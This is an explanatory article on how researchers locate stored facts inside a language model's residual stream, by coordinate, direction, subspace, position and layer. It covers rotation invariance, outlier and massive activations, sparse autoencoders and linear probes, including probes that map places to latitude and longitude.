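# Locating stored facts in a language model's residual stream by dimension, position and layer

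## What it means to ask where a model keeps a fact

Fact localisation, or knowledge localisation, is the part of interpretability research that tries to find where a language model stores a particular piece of knowledge. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A reasonably good one will complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with this example. The model learned the fact from its training text, and everything it learned is stored as numbers, over a billion of them even in a model considered small today.

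The question is partly of practical interest because a developer might want to correct one wrong fact without retraining the whole model. "Where" can mean at least three different things, and the answer may differ for each. Distinguishing them first requires some explanation of how the model works.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which "The Space Needle" becomes four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". A token's position is its place in the input. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of d numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position. The model then carries one vector per position through a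 stack of layers.

That running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of it that most later work on stored facts assumes.

Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention component consists of several heads. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, applies a linear transformation to their vectors, and outputs the weighted sum. The MLP works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as comparing the stream with a fixed pattern and then contributing a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern matched.

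The model then adds both outputs to what was already there:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at position i after layer l is x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l), where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after the attention output has been added. In GPT-J, another model common in this literature, both components read the stream from before the layer, x(i, l−1). The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that for a fixed input one can fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights, so the formula remains a good approximation.

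Because the rule only adds to the stream, the stream at any point equals the original embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far at that position. No layer overwrites the vector, so layer 40 can read what layer 5 added as directly as layer 6 can, without the layers in between having to pass it along. The stream therefore works as a shared memory. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Information stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this.

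A fact that persists in the residual stream may still be hard to find there, because far more neurons add to the stream's vector than it has coordinates (the d numbers that make it up). An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway up a 48-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the coordinates by about 96 to one.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position only, which in the Space Needle prompt is the position of "of". The building's name comes several positions earlier, so information has to move from there to the last position.

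Only attention can move information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and in models of this type it only moves information forwards. The stream at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", is therefore identical whether the prompt goes on "is located in the city of" or "opened in the year". If Seattle is present at "le", it is present as one of several things about the Space Needle that the model might need.

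*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that replaces the conventional residual connections with "hyper-connections", which keep n parallel streams at each position, in the notation of *GHC* (2026). Learned weights combine the streams into each component's input, other weights distribute its output back among them, and a matrix can mix the streams with one another. Several other recent large models use a simplified version without the mixing. Most of the evidence about stored facts comes from models with a single stream, and how well it applies to models with parallel streams is an open question.

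### Two prompts

Researchers usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute, which many papers call the object. In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being located in a city, and the attribute is Seattle.

The city is the answer in the Space Needle prompt and the subject in the Paris prompt, so there are different things to look for in each. The Space Needle prompt never mentions Seattle, so if Seattle turns up in the stream, the model's weights must have supplied it. The Paris prompt names the city in its first token, and the city has many attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around prompts such as "Paris is in the continent of", lists six for cities: country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent. For Paris, we therefore also have to ask whether any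 part of the vector holds the country without the other five. A clean separation may not exist, partly because the country determines the continent, though not the reverse.

Studies of this kind normally keep only prompts that the model already answers correctly. For a prompt almost identical to the Space Needle one, Hase and colleagues recorded a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle", so there was clearly a stored fact to locate. Filtering prompts this way is sensible, but most of the results therefore describe successful recall and may not apply when a model gets a fact wrong.

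### How large the search is

The stream has three axes: position, layer and coordinate. One position at one layer is a site, and each site holds one vector. GPT-2 XL, the largest model that Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained, has 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates. It is tiny and old by current standards, but Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, note that interpretability researchers still commonly use it. Counting one vector after each layer gives:

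| Input to GPT-2 XL | Positions | Sites | Numbers in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the country of" | 6 | 288 | 460,800 |
| "The Space Needle is located in the city of" | 10 | 480 | 768,000 |
| The longest input the model accepts | 1,024 | 49,152 | 78,643,200 |

A computer can easily check 480 sites one at a time. Searching within a site is harder, because a fact need not have its own coordinate among the 1,600. Rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The candidates inside a site therefore include every direction (a unit vector, usually a mixture of many coordinates) and every subspace (the set of combinations of a few directions), and there are infinitely many of both.

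These counts are all of activations, the numbers a model computes afresh for each input. One can also look for a fact in the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,542 million weights. It has 6,400 MLP neurons per layer, or 307,200 in total, and their input and output vectors make up about 983 million of the weights, nearly two thirds of the model.

### Three questions inside one

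"Where is the fact stored?" can be a question about weights. Some of the weights in a trained model cause it to link the Space Needle to Seattle, and they exist even when the model isn't running. Evidence about where the fact is stored in this sense has to involve the weights themselves. A researcher can work out which association a weight matrix implements, or can alter the matrix and check whether the model's answer changes across different phrasings while unrelated facts stay the same. But if changing a layer makes the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle, this shows only that the layer can override the original fact, which may have come from somewhere else.

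Asking where a model keeps a fact can also mean asking which sites in the stream contain the information, during a run, that the answer is Seattle. The evidence comes from decoding. A researcher trains a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from the vector at a site, or applies a lens, a map from the vector to a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. "Present" therefore always means present to a particular decoder. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) states its main claim as decodability under named decoders, having found that its three decoding methods disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual items. A sufficiently flexible probe could also learn for itself the step from the token "Paris" to France, and it would then find France in the embedding, before the model had computed anything.

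Finally, the question can be about which sites would change the answer if their contents were different. Even accurate decoding cannot settle this, a point made in the title of *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). Answering it requires an intervention, such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run and measures the change in output. Causal tracing, the best-known method for facts, is a version of this. A positive result shows that the site matters for that prompt and that replacement. A negative result at one site is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information elsewhere could have preserved the answer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a related topic, how a model represents a task it has inferred from examples in its prompt. Changing any single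 position did nothing, and nearly all of them had to be changed together to have an effect.

To see how the answers can differ, suppose GPT-2 XL processed the Space Needle prompt as follows. In the early layers, attention gathers the pieces of the name at "le". At layer 15, some MLP neurons match the pattern for the Space Needle and add a vector for Seattle to the stream at "le". At layer 30, an attention head copies that vector to "of", where it stays until the unembedding gives "Seattle" the top score. Real models are messier, but the architecture allows this.

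In this story the weights that hold the fact are in the MLP of layer 15. (One might want to include the head at layer 30, whose own weights have to carry the vector across in a usable form, and it is not obvious how to draw that line.)

Seattle is present at many more sites than that, because the residual stream keeps what is added to it. One addition at one layer leaves Seattle at 53 of the 480 sites, 34 at "le" (after layers 15 to 48) and 19 at "of" (after layers 30 to 48).

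The answer depends on Seattle being present at only 34 of those 53 sites. Once the head at layer 30 has copied it, a researcher could delete the original at "le" from the remaining 19 sites without changing the output. The last of these sites comes after layer 48, when no attention layers remain to carry anything from "le" to "of". The architecture alone therefore guarantees that this site's contents cannot affect the answer, even if a probe reads Seattle from it perfectly.

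A site can also affect the answer without containing the fact. In this example, the vector at "le" after layer 10 holds the building's name but nothing about its city. If we replace it with the corresponding vector from the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the model will answer "Paris". A strong effect from patching therefore does not show that the site contains Seattle, since it may contain only what a later layer needs to look Seattle up.

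Such gaps also occur in real models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts and then, after training on newer ones, stopped producing them in answer to questions. The model still assigned statements of those facts much of the likelihood they had gained from the original training, so its weights held something that did not appear in its answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* covers the corresponding gap within a single run, where a correct answer can be decoded from the residual stream but the model outputs a wrong one.

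*Relation Before Entity* (2026) treats the layer at which information becomes available at the last position and the layer at which it begins to control what the model generates as separate things to measure. Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a run carries factual information, as causal tracing does, is different from finding which weights to change so that the model expresses a different fact. Sound work on one of these problems may not help with the other.

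## Coordinates, directions and subspaces

The most literal way to locate a fact within a site would be to name its coordinate, meaning its place in the vector's list of numbers. The architecture gives no reason to expect that, for example, coordinate 275 of the 1,600 in GPT-2 XL's residual stream goes up whenever the text concerns France, although training complicates the picture. The word "dimension" is ambiguous because people use it for a coordinate, for the length of the list and for any direction in the space.

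### The rotation argument

Every component reads the stream through a weight matrix. Each row of the matrix has one weight per coordinate, and the component receives the weighted sum, or dot product. Take a stream with only two coordinates, h = (3, 4), and a reader with weights w = (0.6, 0.8):

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

Now turn both vectors by 90 degrees, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The stream becomes (−4, 3) and the reader becomes (−0.8, 0.6):

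(−0.8) × (−4) + 0.6 × 3 = 5

The reader receives the same number, although both of the stream's coordinates have changed. The same holds in 1,600 coordinates, because a rotation R preserves every dot product: (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. Rotating a whole model means rotating the embeddings and everything the layers write to the stream, then rotating every matrix that reads from the stream to match, including the unembedding. Normalisation doesn't interfere much, because it divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation preserves, and its separate scale for each coordinate can be folded into the next matrix beforehand. Every output probability stays the same, but coordinate 275 now holds a mixture of all the old coordinates.

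Interpretability researchers express this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. A basis is a choice of axes, and it is privileged if something in the architecture or training makes those axes special. MLP neurons do have such axes, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately. The architecture gives no reason for the residual stream to have a France coordinate, but a given trained model could still have one.

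A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being about France. Suppose training gives each feature a random direction. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, which is 1/40 for d = 1,600. If the France feature is present with a strength of 10, it adds or subtracts about 0.25 at a typical coordinate, where it mixes with similar amounts from every other feature. Setting coordinate 275 to zero would typically reduce France's own contribution along its direction from 10 to about 9.994.

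Removing a direction is different from removing a coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, zeroing the first coordinate of h leaves (0, 4), from which the reader still gets 3.2. Subtracting (w·h)w, the part of h that lies along w, reduces the reader's result to zero. In this example the subtraction also removes all of h, because h happens to equal 5w.

### Some coordinates do stand out

If features pointed in random directions, no coordinate should look different from the rest. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why some do. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues ran a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever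 exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

A threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread. For the d numbers x in one stream vector, with mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

The baseline is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a random direction. A stream vector is a sum of features, each a direction multiplied by a strength, and a sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. So if the features had random directions, the coordinates of a single vector would look like d draws from a Gaussian. At the other extreme, a vector with all its length in one of 1,280 coordinates has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280.

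The kurtosis of the real vectors was far above 3. After a fixed random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the particular axes. (A kurtosis of 3 would not have proved the opposite, since features whose own strengths follow a Gaussian can also produce it.)

Normalisation was one suspected cause of the outliers, because the usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with one scale shared by all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were slightly more extreme.

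Rounding error was another possible explanation, because computers might add numbers of very different sizes more accurately when those numbers are in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated all the weights of this modified model, which should be exactly symmetric under rotation, by a random matrix. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds.

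They then trained two models with rotations built in. In one, every component read from and wrote to the stream through the same fixed random rotation, which separates the axes of the stream from the axes in which the layers compute. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the outliers reappeared in the axes in which the layers compute. With independent rotations, they nearly vanished there too, which suggests that the layers build up the outliers together and can do so only when they share axes.

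This left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, as a possible cause. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes rotates the update with them. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's update separately, using that weight's history of gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but did not test this by switching optimisers.

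In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, changing the optimiser while keeping the architecture fixed. They also built OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients, applies Adam's rescaling in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back.

| Optimiser | Normalisation scale | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
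| Adam | One, shared | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also rescales each weight) | One, shared | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One, shared | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One, shared | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One, shared | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The SGD models needed eight times as much training, but SGD with momentum then nearly removed the effect without making the model worse. OrthoAdam removed it completely. Adam's separate treatment of each weight is therefore one cause of the outliers. Giving every coordinate its own normalisation scale can also produce them, since doing so brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam (last row). The earlier normalisation experiment shows only that outliers can arise without such scales, not that the scales play no part. Kaul and colleagues also had to change the softmax inside attention, and with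 the ordinary one the kurtosis returned to 323.

At a larger scale, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, likewise found that a new optimiser alone was not enough to prevent outliers. They combined it with a shared normalisation scale and an extra matrix next to the embeddings, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers on a trillion tokens. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, the outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks and the Adam model 41.5. A model evidently does not need outlier coordinates for the knowledge these benchmarks require.

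### What the large coordinates do

In models that have these coordinates, whether they are a good place to look for facts depends partly on the kind of large value. An outlier coordinate is large at most positions. A massive activation is much larger, but it appears at only a few positions and always in the same few coordinates.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was around 2,000, and the median activation was 0.2. When they set four of these massive activations to zero at one layer, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set them to their averages over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%.

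The second result makes it very unlikely that these values store facts, because a number that can be the same for every input cannot distinguish Paris from Rome. The zeroing test alone could have suggested that coordinate 1415 held a great deal of knowledge, since deleting it destroys the model's answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe these values as fixed bias terms. These values attract attention to their positions, which lets an attention head direct its attention there when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

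Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, added a second normalisation step to a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, so they regard massive activations as a by-product of the architecture. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave small models a separate, protected stream and had the unembedding read only from that stream. The massive activations reappeared in it, which Vemula takes as a sign that they serve a purpose. Both papers treat the values as nearly independent of the input, so neither gives much reason to look for a fact there.

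Massive activations can get in the way of a search, however. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that over 98% of the vocabulary triggered them when placed at the first position, but rarely did so later. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the vector. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,500, normalisation divides every number by about 39, so 0.2 becomes 0.005. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token was. GPT-2 also has its massive activations at the first token, and it doesn't automatically insert a special start token there. In "Paris is in the country of", the subject is therefore at the one position where a large constant is likely to swamp it. Putting other text before the subject would avoid this.

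Coordinate numbering also has no meaning across models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the affected token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a run, the same coordinates remained the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000.

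Outlier coordinates in the last layer vary with the input in a useful way. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Pythia-12b has 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, whereas removing 36 random coordinates made practically no difference. When they kept only the 36 outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages and used only 195 different tokens in total. Five of the eight models behaved like this. The outliers make common words more likely, and the model predicts a rarer word when the other coordinates together outweigh that effect. The information that specifies an answer like "Seattle" therefore has to come largely from the other coordinates.

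The best evidence for content in a single coordinate comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. Applying a simple threshold to the highest-variance coordinate gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, against 81.9% for the full model. For BERT, the same method averaged 69.4%, against 83.6% for the full model. So one coordinate can hold a one-bit answer, at least after the model has been trained to produce it. Other coordinates can hold the answer too. On one task where BERT's top coordinate did badly, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance did almost as well as the whole model. Using one coordinate to identify one country among nearly two hundred, in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for that task, is much harder.

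In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ordinary coordinates, which make up the great majority, mean more than random directions do. They ran 12 models on 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, and measured the correlation on held-back sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, and the original axes also matched brain recordings and linguistic features better than randomly rotated ones. The best rotation they could find did better still. They call the axes "partially canonical", which seems fair, though a drop from 0.27 to 0.25 is far too small to suggest one coordinate per concept. Their linguistic features covered grammar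 and word meanings, and they did not test facts about particular cities or buildings.

### More features than coordinates

Even with ideal axes, 1,600 coordinates might be too few to give each property of text its own axis. A space with d coordinates has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more than 1,600 properties. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent them all by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. De Varda and colleagues describe it as a proposed explanation for why many single units respond to several unrelated things.

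Three features represented as directions in a two-dimensional space interfere with each other. Their unit vectors are most widely spaced when each pair is 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is then −0.5. If only feature B is present, with a strength of 1, measuring feature A by taking the dot product with its vector gives −0.5 instead of 0.

Features interfere much less in a large space. Two random directions in a 1,600-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 1/40, positive or negative. If 100 other features are active with a strength of 1, their interference partly cancels, and the total interference when reading one feature is typically about √100/40 = 0.25, so a feature with a strength of 1 is still easy to detect. With 1,600 features active, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal.

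These totals depend on how many features are active together, and hardly at all on how many the model has. A model could therefore have 20,000 features in 1,600 coordinates if only a small share are active in any one text. This is plausible for facts, since few sentences are about both the Space Needle and the Treaty of Utrecht. But the features would overlap, so removing the France direction also removes a little of every feature that isn't exactly perpendicular to it. Training may well put related features, such as France and Belgium, closer together than chance would.

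### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features from their sum. Researchers collect a very large number of stream vectors, usually from one layer, and train a small network to rewrite each vector x using a dictionary of m directions, v₁ to vₘ, where m is larger than d. It first computes a strength for every direction:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned reader for feature i and bᵢ is a learned offset. A negative offset acts as a threshold. If interference typically contributes 0.25, an offset of −0.4 turns most of it into an exact zero while a real feature with a strength of 1 still gets through. The network then rebuilds the vector from the directions that remain, plus a constant vector c:

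x̂ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ). The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the total strength, with the directions held to a fixed length so that the network can't cheat by making them longer. Without this penalty the problem would have no unique answer, because with more directions than coordinates there are endless ways to write the same vector. The penalty favours ways that use few directions, which is a sensible guess if the model's own features really are sparse. (Some versions set a limit on the number of active directions instead.)

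Finally, researchers have to interpret each direction, usually by reading the passages where it is most active. If direction 8,112 is active mainly in passages about France, it may represent France.

An SAE helps with localisation by replacing the infinitely many directions at a site with a finite list. But the list depends on the dictionary size and on λ, both of which the researcher chooses, and the copy x̂ is never perfect, so the fact could be in the remainder, x − x̂. The training objective also doesn't require later layers to use the directions, so a France direction in an SAE still needs a causal test. Benchmarks like RAVEL can test whether such directions separate a city's country from its other attributes.

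### Directions for values, subspaces for attributes

One direction can be enough for a property that is a single value or a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a city is in France. An attribute with many values generally needs a subspace. Placing n countries at equal distances from one another takes n − 1 coordinates, or 199 for 200 countries. A model might use fewer by letting neighbours overlap, but there is no obvious reason to expect all the countries to lie along one direction. The component of h in a k-dimensional subspace is the sum of h's components along any k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Rotating the model also rotates the subspace, so a claim about the subspace remains true, but a claim about coordinate 275 does not.

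Choosing the directions along which the stream varies most can simply select the outliers again. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with massive activations, while Llama-3-8B and similar models needed hundreds.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* found very large activations in the GPT-2 models, among others, so the warning applies to much of the literature on stored facts.

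Activations may also vary little along the directions that matter for the output. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda measured the angle between the main axes of variation and the unembedding direction of the token the model predicts. The angle was about 84 to 87 degrees. This is not very surprising, since unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular anyway, but it means that ranking directions by variance won't pick out the unembedding direction. Guda also cautions that a prediction of "Paris" is not evidence that the model stores Paris along that token's unembedding direction.

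Someone who claims that a model stores a city's country in "dimension 275" should therefore name a direction or a subspace, give the vectors that define it, and say which trained model, position and layer they come from. Coordinate 275 is itself a direction, so it could be the right one. Showing this would require comparing it with the coordinates of randomly rotated copies of the same vectors, and replacing its value with its average as well as with zero.

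## What probes can decode at a position and layer

The usual way to find a direction for an attribute is to train a linear probe. A researcher picks a site, such as the last token of a city's name after layer 20, runs the model on many cities, and records the stream's vector x at that site each time. The probe has to predict the attribute from x alone:

ŷ = Wx + b

For a single number such as latitude, W is one row of d weights, and that row gives the probe's direction. For a choice among countries, W has one row per country, so the probe gives each country a score. Training changes only W and b, not the language model.

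Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression, which has an exact solution. Put the vectors for n places in the rows of a matrix A and their true latitudes and longitudes in the rows of Y. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², which are

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here W has one column per output instead of one row per output, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Solving this takes little compute, so a researcher can train a separate probe after every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

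### Stopping the probe from learning the facts itself

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels for 1,000 cities, even random ones, so its accuracy on those cities is no evidence about the model. Researchers therefore test it on cities left out of training. Testing on new sentences about the training cities isn't enough, because the probe may have memorised each city's country.

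Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising words. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorisation. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

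Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer did slightly better on the real tags than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The layer with the highest probe accuracy therefore may not be the one that represents the property best.

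*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural comparison, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task. For facts, a simpler limitation is that a probe can't predict random labels for cities it wasn't trained on. The random country assigned to Paris gives no information about the one assigned to Lyon, so the control will score at chance and selectivity will look excellent. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but that conclusion seems too strong here. A probe could still place an unfamiliar town in France because its name shares pieces with other French names. Ruling that out requires running the same probe on vectors that the language model has not processed.

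### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark's largest dataset had 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places. They ran each name through models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and took the vector at the last token of the name. They scored the probes' location predictions by R² on places held out from the probes' training. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location.

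Accuracy rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the way through the layers, R² was 0.881 for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.896 with 13 billion and 0.911 with 70 billion. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units raised the 70-billion-parameter model's R² only to 0.926, so the representation was close to linear. For places within New York City, the best linear R² was only 0.359. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name made almost no difference.

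About a quarter of the names included a state or province. The researchers rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read from the state's name. But the state is still in the input, and attention can carry it to the last token. A probe could therefore roughly locate these places even if the model stores only the location of the state or province.

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a more serious objection to their own work. If the model had a direction for each country and nothing finer, the probe could give the France direction a weight of 46, the Italy direction a weight of 43, and so on for every country. It would decode both Lyon and Lille as 46 degrees north, when the true values are about 45.8 and 50.6. The map would look good, but the model would represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned all the geography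 from its training labels.

To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. In plots, the probe put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. They regarded this as weak evidence that the model itself represents some geography, and noted that features for larger regions could produce the same result.

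### How much of the map is in the word statistics

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on the same places using static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Each place's vector was the average of the vectors for the words in its name, so no network processed the name. Because the static embeddings have 300 coordinates and the transformer vectors have thousands, Barenholtz also reduced the transformer vectors to their 300 main axes of variation.

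| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Correlation within countries (latitude, longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06, 0.05 |
| Word2Vec word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, before any layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 axes | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.18, 0.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full vector | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20, 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 axes | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.29, 0.18 |
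| Llama-2-7B, full vector | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35, 0.23 |
| The average location of the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 | none |

Matching the number of coordinates barely changes the comparison. On this measure, plain word embeddings score half to two thirds as high as Llama-2-7B. The last row of the table supports Gurnee and Tegmark's worry, since a predictor given only the country would beat every model listed.

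Part of the remaining gap comes from working out which place a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so two towns with the same name get different vectors. For the 89% of places with such a vector, the article vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.77 and 0.81 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. For the year in which historical figures died, the article vectors (0.80) were statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B (0.82). The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because each one already identifies its place and the dataset comes from the text they were trained on.

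Once the referent is known, word statistics account for nearly nine tenths of Llama-2-7B's R² on places. However, similar R² values can hide large differences in error. Pythia-2.8B matches the article vectors on R², but its typical error was 1,192 km, about half their 2,448 km. Llama-2-7B's typical error was 758 km.

Barenholtz's results also contain some evidence that Llama-2-7B's vectors encode where a place is within its country. After he removed everything in the vectors that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, because a probe trained on the full vectors mainly fits differences between countries. When he also removed what averaged word embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so the embeddings don't explain most of this information.

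When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, probes on every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average location. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude; for GloVe, it was −0.52 and −0.89. This counts against a ready-made global coordinate system, but the test is harsh because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes that are rare in its training data.

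Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word statistics contain a map. Embeddings built from these statistics approximately record how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If, for place names, this depends only on the distance between the places, then the main axes of variation in the embeddings are waves across the map, with the slowest-varying waves first. A linear probe can approximate latitude with a weighted sum of a few slow waves. The proof assumes evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around at the edges, but the leading axes for the 48 contiguous US states look similar in the theory, in word embeddings and in a language model.

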